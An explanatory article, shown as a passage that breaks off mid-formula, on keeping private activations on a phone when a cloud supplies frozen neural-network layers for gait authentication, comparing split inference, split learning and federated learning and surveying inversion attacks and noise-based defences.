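# Keeping private activations on the device while the cloud supplies frozen feature layers: what this protects and what it does not

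## What do the cloud and the device exchange when they share a neural network?

In feature transfer, a cloud service trains the first few layers of a neural network on public data and sends them to a phone. The phone keeps those layers fixed, runs its owner's private data through them, and trains the remaining layers. *A Framework for Behavioral Biometric Authentication using Deep Metric Learning* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for a phone that recognises its owner by their walk. The paper argued that a curious cloud cannot reconstruct the private data because it never receives the numbers the phone computes from it, and that the data used to train the downloaded layers is already public.

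There are several other ways to divide a network between a phone and a cloud service, and the common ones all send the cloud something computed from private data. To judge the argument, readers need to know what is sent in each direction and who might see it.

### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. *Neurosurgeon* (Kang, Hauswald and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a graph of neurons, each of which applies a function to its input to produce an output. A layer is a group of neurons that apply the same function to different parts of the input, and each layer's output is the next layer's input.

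When someone walks with a phone in their pocket, its accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes many times a second. Wang and colleagues turn this signal into spectrograms, which show how much energy the movement has at each frequency over time, and stack the three axes into one image of 33 by 42 numbers. This image is the input, *x*.

A convolutional layer slides small filters across the input. At each position, it multiplies the numbers in the filter by the input numbers underneath and adds up the products. For example, sliding the filter (−1, +1) along the raw acceleration readings 1, 1, 4, 9, 9 gives 0, 3, 5, 0. The outputs are large only where the acceleration is rising. Real layers have many filters, and training sets the numbers in them, which are called weights. Some other layers replace every negative number with zero, and others keep only the largest number in each small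 region (pooling). A fully connected layer, usually near the end, takes weighted sums of all the previous layer's outputs.

The privacy question depends on the difference between weights and activations. Weights stay the same from one input to the next. Activations are the numbers a layer outputs for one particular input, so this morning's walk and last night's walk give different activations under the same weights. The activations at a chosen layer, used as a description of the input, are called a feature vector. If φ is the first *k* layers and *g* is the layers after them, the network computes *g*(φ(*x*)) for an input *x*, and *h* = φ(*x*) is the feature vector at layer *k*. Inversion means working back from *h* to *x*.

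Training starts from random weights. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error with a single number called the loss, and works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (step size) × (gradient for that weight)

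Backpropagation calculates gradients backwards, from the last layer to the first. Freezing φ means that the phone trains only *g*, so it can stop the calculation at layer *k* + 1. The phone needs the feature vectors *h* and the correct answers to do this. Gradients depend on the examples used to compute them, so they carry information about those examples.

### Why early layers can serve someone else's data

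Transfer learning reuses layers trained on one task for another. It works because early layers tend to learn patterns that are useful for almost any task, while the last layers are specific to the network's own task. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) measured where in the network layers change from general to task-specific. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 image categories into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. Then they copied the first *n* layers of the A network into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B from random weights.

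With one or two copied layers, the new network did almost as well as one trained on B from the start, which classified 62.5% of the pictures correctly. Copying three layers reduced accuracy a little, and copying four to seven reduced it more. Part of that loss came from splitting the network rather than from the change of task. When Yosinski and colleagues copied layers from the B network back into a network for B, accuracy still fell if they cut in the middle, most at layers four and five. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and training new upper layers did not restore that fit. At layers six and seven, the loss came more from the features being specialised to task A. Transfer also got worse when A and B were less alike, with man-made objects in one and natural objects in the other.

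The alternative to freezing the copied layers is fine-tuning them, which means continuing to train them on the new data. Yosinski and colleagues explain that the choice usually depends on the amount of data. With few examples and many weights, fine-tuning may overfit, meaning that the network fits the quirks of its examples and does worse on new ones, so practitioners often freeze the layers. This reason is statistical and would apply equally if the data were public.

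Similarly, for motion data, Wang and colleagues expect early layers to act as edge detectors that find where the energy in a spectrogram is concentrated, which should be equally useful for different people's walks.

### Four ways to divide the work

The idea of splitting a network between two layers, so that the phone runs one part and the cloud runs the other, goes back to Neurosurgeon, a scheduling program from the University of Michigan. It was designed to save time and battery power. At that time, assistants such as Siri ran the whole network in a data centre, and uploading the speech or images was the slow part. Using the image classifier AlexNet, Kang and colleagues found that uploading one 152-kilobyte picture took 95 milliseconds over Wi-Fi and more than 870 over 3G, while the computation took 6 milliseconds on the cloud's graphics processor and 81 on a mobile one.

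Neurosurgeon predicts the total time for every possible cut and picks the fastest. For a cut after layer *j*, the total is the predicted phone time for layers 1 to *j*, the time to upload layer *j*'s output, and the predicted cloud time for the remaining layers. A variant minimises the phone's energy use instead. In AlexNet, the early convolutions enlarge the data and the pooling layers shrink it again, so over Wi-Fi the best cut came after the last pooling layer and was twice as fast as sending the image. Across eight applications, Neurosurgeon gave answers 3.1 times faster on average and reduced the phone's energy use by 59.5%. The calculation does not include privacy, and for speech recognition the fastest option was always to upload the input and run everything in the cloud.

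In split inference, the phone computes *h* from private data and sends it to the cloud, which computes *g*(*h*) and returns the answer. In Neurosurgeon, both sides hold the complete model, so the cloud also knows φ exactly. The approach is still in use, and *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models over wide-area networks. The raw input stays on the phone, so people often credit split inference with protecting privacy, but *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) points out that the activations sent to the cloud may still leak sensitive information about the input.

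Split learning uses the same cut during training. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes versions for hospitals that cannot pool their patient records. A radiology centre runs its scans through the layers up to the cut and sends the outputs to a server. The server finishes the forward pass, computes the loss, runs backpropagation down to the cut, and returns the gradients at that one layer. The centre uses them to update its own layers. This cycle repeats throughout training, so the server receives activations for every scan many times.

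The main attraction is that the client does less computing. Vepakomma and colleagues report that, with 100 clients on a standard image task, each client performs about 0.15 trillion operations, compared with 29.4 trillion in federated learning.

In the plain version, the client also sends the server the labels (here, the diagnoses), because the server needs them to compute the loss. A U-shaped version runs the last few layers on the client, so the labels stay there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that this doubles the traffic, but they also give a reason to accept it. When a language model learns to predict the next word, the labels are the training text shifted by one place, so a client that uploads the labels also uploads the text.

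In federated learning, each participating device trains the whole network instead of splitting it with the cloud. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) describes a method in which a server sends the current model to a random selection of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data for a while and sends back the result. The server then averages the results, giving more weight to phones with more examples. Raw data and activations stay on the phone, but the updates sent to the server are derived from that data. The paper mentions an extreme case, a simple text model that counts words, where the non-zero gradients reveal exactly which words the user typed. Attempts to recover training data from updates or gradients are called gradient inversion.

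Feature transfer builds on the Neurosurgeon cut but puts the upper layers on the phone instead of in the cloud. The cloud runs public samples through φ and sends the phone both φ and the resulting feature vectors, which in the walking case describe other people's walks. The phone freezes φ, computes *h* for its owner's data, and trains *g*. The two sides have to agree beforehand on the structure and weights of the first *k* layers, so the uplink still carries some traffic, but none of it has to be computed from private data.

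| Arrangement | Who runs the upper layers | Cloud to device | Device to cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split inference | Cloud | The answer for each input | Private activations at the cut |
| Split learning | Cloud (in the U-shaped version, the device has the last few) | Gradients at the cut; in the U-shaped version also the server's activations | Private activations at the cut, plus labels; in the U-shaped version, gradients instead of labels |
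| Federated learning | Device, during training | The current full model | Model updates computed from private data |
| Feature transfer | Device | The first *k* layers and feature vectors of public samples | Nothing computed from private data |

In the last row, the phone uploads no private data because it has all the layers it needs to finish the computation. Freezing φ isn't enough to ensure this, since a phone could freeze φ and still upload the private activations *h* for every walk, as in split inference.

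### Who might be looking

The harm a data flow can do depends on who observes it. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey, warns that a system with strong privacy guarantees against the analysts who use a model may offer none against the server that trains it. Four observers matter for feature transfer.

One possible adversary is an honest-but-curious cloud, which follows the protocol but keeps a record of it and analyses the record to learn about others. *SoK* (2024), a review of verifiable federated learning, gives this as the standard meaning of the term, which comes from cryptography. Wang and colleagues assume this kind of cloud, whose providers "follow protocols but are free to use what they see". In split learning the record would hold activations for the entire private dataset, while in feature transfer it holds mostly what the cloud itself sent.

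A malicious cloud may depart from the protocol in any way that benefits it. It can read every message it receives, as a curious one can, and it can also tamper with the training. This matters in feature transfer because the cloud supplies every weight in φ, and a phone that receives unusual layers will freeze them and use them like any others. The threat model of Wang and colleagues does not include such a cloud. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a review of attacks on split learning, make the same distinction between passive attackers, who only watch, and active ones, who interfere. They write that passive attacks are harder to detect but give the attacker less control.

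Another user who installs the same app downloads the same layers and public feature vectors, and can study them for as long as they like. This user sees no traffic from the phone owner's device, so their access could expose only the people whose data the cloud used for training.

The last type of attacker is on the phone, and ranges from an ordinary app to someone with full control of the device. In 2020, Wang and colleagues noted that Android and iOS let any app read the motion sensors, so an app could collect the walking signal without accessing the neural network. Someone with full control can inspect the model and the activations in memory. A trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the processor whose memory other software cannot read, may limit what even this attacker sees.

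These observers also differ in how much they know about the network. An attacker with white-box access knows a model's architecture and weights, whereas one with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also requires knowledge of the training data for a white-box attack, and would call an attacker who has the model but not its training data grey-box. By the first definition, both kinds of cloud and every other user have white-box access to φ, since the cloud made it and the users downloaded it. Only an attacker with full control of the phone also gets *g*, because the cloud does not know even the structure of the layers above the cut. An inversion attack starts from φ and *h*. A cloud that runs split inference holds both, but in feature transfer it has φ and no private *h*.

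## How does feature transfer work, and what does it cost in accuracy?

Wang and colleagues introduced feature transfer to save time. Their gait authentication system could already train its whole network on the phone, so the owner's recordings would have stayed there either way. Taking the early layers from the cloud made training much faster but reduced accuracy in most of their tests.

### Learning to recognise one person's walk

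The system runs in the background and checks whether the person carrying the phone is its owner. To learn the difference, it needs examples of other people's walks as well as the owner's. The cloud supplies the other people's walks from public datasets. Wang and colleagues also tried a one-class support vector machine, an older method that learns only from the owner's examples and rejects anything unlike them. It caught 80 to 90% of impostors, but it rejected the owner so often that its overall accuracy was between 51% and 67%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

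The network compares two walks at a time, a design called a Siamese network. It runs both walks through the same layers with the same weights, gets a list of numbers for each, and measures the distance *d* between the two lists. Training then uses the contrastive loss:

loss = *d*², if both walks are the owner's

loss = max(*m* − *d*, 0)², if one walk is the owner's and the other is a stranger's

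Wang and colleagues set the margin, *m*, to 1.5. If two of the owner's walks are 0.4 apart, the loss is 0.16, and training pulls them closer. If the owner's walk and a stranger's walk are 0.4 apart, the loss is 1.1², or 1.21, and training pushes them apart until the distance reaches 1.5, where the loss becomes zero. After training, the phone treats a distance below half the margin as a match.

There are usually far more stranger pairs than owner pairs. With 20 recordings of the owner and 20 from each of 19 strangers, the phone could form 400 owner pairs and 7,600 stranger pairs. The phone could run out of memory if it loaded them all, so it keeps only as many stranger pairs as owner pairs, chosen at random.

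Training once is not enough, because people's walks change with injury, illness or mood. When Wang and colleagues trained a system on one session and tested it on another recorded on a different day, it accepted the rightful owner only 16.3% of the time. In a dataset with months between sessions, the rate was 1.1%. Further training on a fifth of the new data raised these rates to 92.4% and 77.6%. The phone can detect that the system needs retraining when it repeatedly rejects someone who then unlocks the phone with a face or fingerprint. If a battery-powered device has to retrain repeatedly, training speed matters.

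### The transfer, step by step

The procedure goes as follows:

1. The cloud and the phone agree on the structure of the first *k* layers, for example the first two convolutional layers.
2. The cloud trains a complete network on public gait recordings, with the task of telling the people in them apart. The phone's owner is not one of these people.
3. The cloud runs the public recordings through the trained network as far as layer *k* and saves the resulting feature vectors.
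4. The cloud sends the phone the weights of the first *k* layers and all the feature vectors.
5. The phone freezes those layers and adds new layers of its own on top. It runs the owner's recordings through the frozen layers, pairs the results with each other and with the public feature vectors, and trains the new layers with the contrastive loss.

The cloud trains its network to identify which of many people is walking, using softmax, a standard loss for choosing between categories. The phone only has to distinguish one person from everybody else. The cloud never has access to the structure or weights of the layers the phone adds.

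Wang and colleagues call the general features from early layers "high-level" and the specialised features from later layers "low-level". Most researchers use these terms the other way round, calling edges low-level features and whole objects high-level ones.

The transfer experiments used a small network called LeNet4, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. By the paper's count, it has about 186,000 weights. Freezing two convolutional layers leaves the phone about 134,000 weights to train, and freezing all three leaves about 82,500.

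### What the phone has to download

Wang and colleagues estimate that the download takes one to two minutes over a 60-megabit mobile connection or 90-megabit campus Wi-Fi. They do not report how much of that time is spent on weights and how much on feature vectors, but the split can be roughly calculated.

LeNet4's first two layers contain about 52,000 weights, which take up about 210 kilobytes at four bytes each. The full download would be 450 megabytes if it took one minute at 60 megabits per second, or 1,350 megabytes if it took two minutes at 90. The weights are therefore less than a thousandth of the download, and nearly all of the rest must be feature vectors computed from other people's walks.

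If each convolution preserves the size of the image and each pooling layer halves its height and width, which fits the paper's weight counts, the feature vector after layer two consists of 64 grids of 8 by 10 numbers. That is 5,120 numbers, or about 20 kilobytes, while the original spectrogram has only 1,386 numbers. With a cut after layer two, the cloud would therefore use less bandwidth if it sent the public spectrograms and let the phone run them through the frozen layers. After layer three, the vector shrinks to 640 numbers, so sending feature vectors would use less bandwidth. Neurosurgeon's measurements on AlexNet followed the same pattern.

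About 22,000 feature vectors of 20 kilobytes each would fit in 450 megabytes. Many of the numbers in them are zero, and Wang and colleagues expect compression to reduce the traffic by a factor of three to five. They also suggest downloading the features in advance over Wi-Fi. The traffic contains information about the people in the public datasets, much more than the weights alone would, but none about the phone's owner.

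### How much time it saves

The experiments used three public gait datasets. McGill has 15-minute walks by 20 people on two days. IDNet has 50 participants, who could wear whatever they liked and carry different types of phone. ZJU has recordings of 153 people in three sessions, made with body-worn sensors that took fewer readings per second than a phone does. Wang and colleagues dropped people with too little data, leaving 30 in IDNet and 136 in ZJU. One person at a time played the phone's owner. The early layers were trained on data from either the other people in the same dataset or one of the other two datasets.

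For one randomly chosen person in McGill, training the whole network took 325 epochs, or passes through the training examples, to bring the loss down to 0.05. It took 2 epochs with layers trained on the other people in McGill, 4 with layers from ZJU and 5 with layers from IDNet. Training was therefore about 160 times faster with the McGill layers, 81 times faster with the ZJU layers and 65 times faster with the IDNet layers. Only the McGill layers reached the speed-up of at least two orders of magnitude that Wang and colleagues describe. These figures come from a single person, so they give little indication of how much the saving varies.

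Freezing layers also makes each epoch faster. Wang and colleagues timed 50 epochs on phones and found that training was three to five times faster with all three convolutional layers frozen than with none frozen. With two frozen, it was more than twice as fast. Convolutional layers take up most of the training time because they apply every filter at each position in the image. In LeNet4, on the same assumptions as before, the second layer does about 17 million multiplications per spectrogram, compared with about 82,000 in the fully connected layer.

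The time saved is modest in absolute terms. On a Google Pixel 2 or Huawei Mate 10, an epoch with 400 samples took less than five seconds for a network several times larger than LeNet4. At that rate, 325 epochs would take up to 27 minutes and 5 epochs less than half a minute. The one-time download might take longer than the 5 epochs of training. But a phone that retrains whenever its owner's walk changes would save this time at every retraining.

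### How much accuracy it loses

The table below gives the accuracy that Wang and colleagues measured, in percent. Each group of three rows is for owners from one dataset, and the number in brackets is the accuracy when the phone trains every layer itself. The middle columns show which dataset the cloud used to train the frozen layers. The last column is the average accuracy over the three sources minus the accuracy without transfer, in percentage points. Guessing would score 50%, because half of the test pairs contain a stranger.

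| Owner's dataset | Frozen layers | Layers from McGill | Layers from IDNet | Layers from ZJU | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGill (96.6) | 1 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 94.8 | −1.9 |
| | 2 | 94.8 | 92.7 | 91.8 | −3.5 |
| | 3 | 93.3 | 90.3 | 90.7 | −5.2 |
| IDNet (93.7) | 1 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 93.6 | +0.5 |
| | 2 | 92.2 | 95.1 | 91.1 | −0.9 |
| | 3 | 87.6 | 94.1 | 89.6 | −3.3 |
| ZJU (94.1) | 1 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 84.7 | −11.3 |
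| | 2 | 83.6 | 81.8 | 83.3 | −11.3 |
| | 3 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 82.9 | −12.5 |

Freezing all three convolutional layers lowers accuracy by about 5 points for McGill, 3 for IDNet and 12 for ZJU. In an authentication system that starts out above 90%, losing even a few points greatly increases the error rate, which rises from 3.4% to 8.6% for McGill owners and from 5.9% to 18.4% for ZJU owners. But these error rates are for single comparisons. In use, the phone compares each new walk with several stored ones and keeps collecting evidence until its confidence is high enough, which normally takes five or six rounds.

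For McGill and IDNet, the results resemble what Yosinski and colleagues found with pictures. Each additional frozen layer costs more, and layers from a different dataset usually do worse than layers from the same one. An IDNet owner with three frozen layers from McGill gets 87.6%, compared with 94.1% when the layers come from other people in IDNet. Freezing two layers instead of three reduces the average loss to 3.5 points for McGill and 0.9 for IDNet. (The paper's text attaches these two figures to the wrong datasets, but its table has them the right way round.)

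ZJU doesn't fit this pattern. Freezing only the first layer, which has fewer than a thousand weights, lowers accuracy almost as much as freezing all three. Differences between datasets, Wang and colleagues' explanation for the loss, can't fully account for it. ZJU's body sensors do differ from the phones in the other two datasets, but accuracy also falls by more than 9 points when the frozen layer comes from ZJU itself. LeNet4 reaches 94.1% when the phone trains the whole network, so the data is not too hard for it. The cause remains unclear, which makes the loss difficult to predict for a new kind of sensor.

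### The three remarks about privacy

After describing the transfer, Wang and colleagues turn to attacks that reconstruct data from a network's activations or from its weights. They give three reasons why their design resists them:

1. The phone keeps the activations it computes from private data, so "curious cloud providers cannot invert the private data".
2. Other users might recover data from the *k* layers they all share, but "the data is public and carries little business value".
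3. The phone does not disclose the weights above layer *k*, so "a third party cannot recover private data from the model parameters".

Wang and colleagues argued these points but ran no inversion tests on them. Their attack experiments tested whether someone could unlock the phone with a stranger's walk or by replaying the owner's sensor readings.

The arguments about activations and upper-layer weights depend on the phone withholding both. The argument about other users depends instead on their data already being public, so that they would lose nothing even if an attack on the shared layers succeeded.

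Using frozen layers from the cloud adds no privacy protection for the owner, because a phone that trains all of LeNet4 itself also keeps its activations and weights. Wang and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that on-device learning preserves data privacy by default. For privacy, feature transfer should therefore be compared with training every layer on the phone, for which the table gives results in brackets. Feature transfer trains faster but is less accurate by a few points, or by a dozen for ZJU. For a larger network that a phone could not train from scratch, the supplied layers might make on-device training possible, which would help privacy indirectly.

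### Products that train on the device

Google published a similar arrangement for Android shortly before the gait paper. *Example on-device model personalization with TensorFlow Lite* (Senchanka, 2019) describes an app built on Google's software for running neural networks on phones. The app used MobileNetV2, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with its last few layers replaced by a small trainable classifier. The user photographed up to four kinds of object and the phone trained the small classifier on the pictures, often with good results from just tens of them. The user provided examples of every category, so the phone did not need feature vectors of public samples, which the gait system needs because its owner can't provide examples of strangers' walks.

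The 2019 method required developers to manage several model files and made it hard to change the network's structure or save the trained weights. The TensorFlow team (2021) added general support for training on Android, but still advised developers to start from a trained model, because training from scratch needs an enormous amount of data and can take days even on powerful servers. The software, which Google now calls LiteRT, still has this feature. Google's *On-Device Training with LiteRT* uses the example of a clothing classifier that the phone continues to train on new pictures. The phone freezes none of the classifier's layers, and Google's only privacy claim is that the data never leaves the device.

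Apple took a similar approach in 2019, when it added updatable neural networks to Core ML, its framework for running models inside apps. An app could supply new examples and get back a version of the model adapted to them. *Model Personalization*, a page in Apple's documentation, still describes this, with the example of a coffee app that learns its user's usual order.

More recently, both companies have concentrated on running large models on the phone, with most of the training done elsewhere. Google's language model for phones, Gemini Nano, is a base that many features share. For each feature, Google trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour while the base stays fixed (Android Developers Blog, May 2025). Google tests each feature and decides whether it needs a new adapter (Android Developers Blog, August 2025). This resembles feature transfer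 because a small part specialises while the shared base stays fixed, but Google trains that part before shipping it, and the phone only runs the result. The user's input stays on the phone because all the processing happens there.

Google and Apple still offer tools for training models on the phone, but these are no longer their main focus. Google now describes LiteRT as an inference engine and recommends a newer programming interface. It keeps the older one, which the training tutorial uses, for backward compatibility. At Apple's developer conference in June 2026, engineers advised developers to use a new framework, Core AI, for new neural network work, and described Core ML as focused on traditional methods such as decision trees. The session summary, Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), names a third framework, MLX, for on-device training. Apple's *Core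 AI* documentation lists functions for running models but none for training them, and Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning* presents MLX mainly as a way to train and fine-tune language models on Macs. In the forum thread *Core ML RIP?*, an Apple engineer confirmed that the company still supports Core ML.

Apple has also withdrawn an option that resembled Google's adapters. Developers could use Apple's Python toolkit to train adapters for its on-device language model, then ship them to users' phones. When a developer asked about an update for the 2026 operating systems, Apple replied in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* that it no longer supported adapters.

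Personal Voice, which Apple introduced in 2023 for people at risk of losing their speech, is the most similar widely available system to the gait system. In the original version, the user read 150 sentences aloud and the device trained overnight. Apple says it needed Wi-Fi only to download the pre-trained models, which were trained on a public dataset of about 1,000 speakers. One model turns the sounds of the text into a description of speech. The device trained only its decoder and the parts that predict the length, pitch and energy of each sound. A second model, the vocoder, turns that description into audio. Apple first considered using the same vocoder for everyone, but the voices often had glitches, noise and odd intonation. Training the whole vocoder on the device took longer, but listeners rated the results 0.43 points higher on a five-point scale. As with the gait network, training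 more of the model took more work but gave better results, and the recordings stayed on the device in either case.

The current version needs only ten phrases and produces a voice in less than a minute, so Apple may have changed the method. The device still creates the voice, but users can now save an encrypted copy to iCloud for use on their other devices. Saving a copy sends data derived from private recordings to the cloud, which the gait system was designed to avoid.

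## What can be recovered from activations that leave the device?

In split inference, the cloud holds both the activations *h* and the layers φ. Researchers have used these to reconstruct recognisable photographs, even at the last layers of large networks. Feature transfer avoids this risk by keeping *h* on the phone. Several groups have tried to make activations safe to send, with mixed results.

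### Solving for the input

Suppose a phone's accelerometer gives three readings, (3, 1, 4). The first layer has two public filters, (1, −1) and (1, 1), and then sets negative outputs to zero. The first filter gives 3 − 1 = 2 and 1 − 4 = −3, which becomes 0. The second gives 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 4 = 5. The phone uploads (2, 0) and (4, 5).

The cloud knows the filters, so it can treat the readings as unknowns and write down what each non-zero output says about them:

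*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 2

*x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4

*x*₂ + *x*₃ = 5

Adding the first two equations gives 2*x*₁ = 6, so *x*₁ is 3. Then *x*₂ is 1 and *x*₃ is 4, and the cloud has the exact signal. Setting the −3 to zero removed information, since a zero shows only that *x*₂ is no larger than *x*₃. That loss made no difference here because the other filter covered the same two readings.

Pooling removes more information. If the layer keeps only the larger of each filter's two outputs, the phone uploads just 2 and 5. Infinitely many signals produce those two numbers, including (3, 1, 4) and (3.5, 1.5, 1). But if the cloud knows that the readings are positive whole numbers, only (3, 1, 4) and (2, 3, 1) remain possible. Knowing what inputs usually look like can make up for some of the information a layer discards, and the strongest attacks on real networks depend on such knowledge.

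The same counting roughly indicates how exposed a walk would be. By the earlier estimate, LeNet4 turns a spectrogram of 1,386 numbers into 5,120 activations after two layers. Even if most of these are zero, there could be enough equations to determine the spectrogram. After three layers there are only 640, so many spectrograms would fit them, and an attacker would need other knowledge to choose between them.

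### Two ways to invert a real network

A real network has too many equations, with too many zeros and pooled values, to solve by hand. One alternative is to search for an input that produces the right activations:

*x*′ = argmin over *x* of [ *d*(φ(*x*), *h**) + λ*R*(*x*) ]

Here *h** is the feature vector that the attacker received, and argmin means the input *x* that minimizes the expression in brackets. The first term, *d*, measures how far the activations of a guess are from *h**. The second, *R*, penalizes inputs that look unrealistic, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

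The search uses the same method as training but adjusts the input instead of the weights. In the example without pooling, a guess of (3, 2, 3) gives the activations (1, 0) and (5, 5). If *d* is the sum of the squared differences and *R* is omitted, *d* is 2 for this guess. Lowering the second reading to 1 reduces *d* to 1, and then raising the third to 4 reduces it to zero.

The other method is to train an inverse network, ψ, which takes activations and outputs the input they came from. Lei, Chen and Chen (2025), in *DRAG*, describe both approaches and write the second one as

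ψ = argmin over ψ of the average of ‖ψ(φ(*x*)) − *x*‖

where the average runs over public examples *x*. The attacker runs the examples through φ, then trains ψ to undo the result. This takes a lot of computing once, but afterwards the attacker can invert any stolen feature vector in a single pass. In the gait system, the cloud would already have the training data for ψ, namely the public walks and their feature vectors.

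Frozen public layers make both methods easier for an attacker. The search needs white-box access because it uses the weights of φ to compute each change to the guess. Lei and colleagues assume this access, and argue that the assumption has become more realistic as more products build on frozen, publicly available networks. An inverse network needs only examples of inputs and outputs, but it works only while φ stays the same. If φ is frozen and shared, one inverse network works against every user of the app.

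In split learning, by contrast, the client's layers keep changing and the server may not have their weights, so the attacker has to build a substitute. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, UnSplit, which alternates between improving its copy of the client's layers and improving its guess at the input. The attack in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) produced much worse reconstructions without the weights, when it could only submit inputs and observe outputs. Freezing the layers therefore makes the owner less safe if the activations leave the phone.

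### How much of a photograph comes back

Lei and colleagues attacked three frozen encoders, networks that turn pictures into feature vectors for other programs to use. Two, CLIP-ViT-B/16 and DINOv2-Base, are vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process a vector for each patch. The third, CLIP-RN50, is convolutional, like the gait network but far larger. The averages are rough because the test used only 30 pictures: 10 everyday scenes, 10 faces and 10 from ImageNet.

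The researchers compared each reconstruction with the original in three ways. MS-SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure at several scales, and gives 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, so a lower score means a closer match. The third measure compares the content of the pictures using features from another network, DINO, and a score of 1 is again the closest match.

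The search attacks in the comparison differ mainly in how they keep their guesses realistic. rMLE (2019) penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. LM (2021) produces its guess with an untrained convolutional network and adjusts the network's weights instead of the pixels, which favours natural-looking images. GLASS (2023) searches only images that a trained image generator can produce.

DRAG, the new attack, uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts with random noise and gradually removes it until a picture appears. At each step, DRAG estimates the finished picture, runs that estimate through φ, and compares the resulting activations with *h**. It then adjusts the next step to bring the two closer. DRAG repeats each of the 250 steps 16 times, which took about 33 minutes on the researchers' server.

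The table shows the structural similarity (MS-SSIM) for CLIP-ViT-B/16, cut at four depths.

| Cut after layer | rMLE | LM | DRAG | Inverse network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

After three layers, an attacker can still recover almost all of the image without a modern image generator. At layer 12, LM's score drops to 0.26 and the best of the older search attacks scores 0.39, while DRAG scores 0.67.

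The plain inverse network scores even higher on structure, at 0.74, but its pictures look less like the originals. Its LPIPS distance is 0.36, against 0.19 for DRAG, and its content similarity is 0.67, against 0.93. It seems to recover the layout of a picture, while DRAG adds convincing detail. Starting DRAG from the inverse network's picture gives 0.73 for structure, 0.17 for LPIPS and 0.95 for content. The generator may fill gaps with plausible but invented detail, so these scores don't prove that every feature of a reconstructed face is correct.

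For the convolutional CLIP-RN50, the best structural score from any of the search attacks fell from 0.98 after the first block of layers to 0.93, 0.91, 0.79 and 0.52 after the next four. LM achieved the 0.98, and DRAG scored highest from the third block on. The gait system freezes two or three convolutional layers, fewer than a large network has in its first few blocks. If the phone uploaded activations from those layers, it would be splitting the network at a shallow depth, where even the older attacks score well.

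When the model is split at a deeper layer, attackers rely more on prior knowledge of what the private images look like. Lei and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion in DRAG with a model trained only on pictures of bedrooms. DRAG's structural score stayed at 0.95 at layer 3 but fell from 0.67 to 0.40 at layer 12, barely better than rMLE's.

Qiu and colleagues found the same dependence with a different kind of generator. Their attack, PFO, uses StyleGAN2, which builds a picture in stages: early stages set the overall appearance and later ones the details. PFO first searches for a good starting code for the generator, then adjusts the generator's internal features one stage at a time, limiting how much each can change so that the picture stays realistic.

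On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the attack reconstructed small pictures of celebrities' faces with structural similarity of 0.95, 0.86 and 0.70 at three successively deeper cuts, compared with 0.89, 0.80 and 0.64 for GLASS. The generator had learned from other people's faces in the same dataset. With a generator trained on a different collection of faces, the scores were 0.92, 0.77 and 0.54. For small pictures of objects and animals, the scores were only 0.36, 0.26 and 0.16. Faces share a common layout, which probably makes them easier to reconstruct.

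### What activations reveal about a person's movements

A spectrogram of a walk is also an image, so the same methods apply in principle. Stable Diffusion would be poorly suited to reconstructing spectrograms, so an attacker would have to train a generator on public walking data or use an inverse network. But an attacker who only wants to know something about the person may not need to reconstruct the signal.

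Osia, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2017), in *A Hybrid Deep Learning Architecture for Privacy-Preserving Mobile Analytics*, tested whether the cloud could work out a person's gender from activations sent to it for activity recognition. The motion data came from 24 people who walked, jogged and used stairs with an iPhone in their front pocket. The researchers cut an activity-recognition network into a phone part and a cloud part, froze the layers up to the cut, and trained new upper layers to predict gender from the activations. The predictions became less accurate at deeper cuts, as the layers discarded information that wasn't needed to recognise the activity.

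This test follows the same steps as feature transfer, except that the attacker, not the phone, trains the upper layers. With two frozen layers, the gait system was 92 to 95% accurate for McGill owners, so its activations still contain enough information to identify the owner. A cloud provider that received them could train similar layers and recognise the owner's walk without inverting the activations. It would need to know which ones came from the owner, but an account name would be enough for that.

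Osia and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the inputs to a network that recognises gender from photographs of faces. They trained a decoder on activations from a cut deep in the network, and it mostly recovered the original pictures. They concluded that splitting a network isn't enough to guarantee privacy.

### Adding noise

One way to protect activations is to add random noise to them before they leave the phone. *Not Just Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) presents ARDEN, a system that does this. The phone runs frozen layers from a network trained on public data, as in feature transfer, but the upper layers run in the cloud.

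The phone first sets some of the input values to zero, either at random or because the user wants to hide them. It runs the rest through the frozen layers and scales down the activations if any of them exceeds a limit, *B*. It then adds noise to each activation and uploads the result.

ARDEN expresses its protection as differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can depend on any one item of the input. If a system is ε-differentially private, changing one item can't make any output more than *e*^ε times as likely. A small ε therefore means strong protection. When the phone adds noise after the last frozen layer, ARDEN's formula is

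ε = ln[(1 − μ)*e*^(2σ) + μ]

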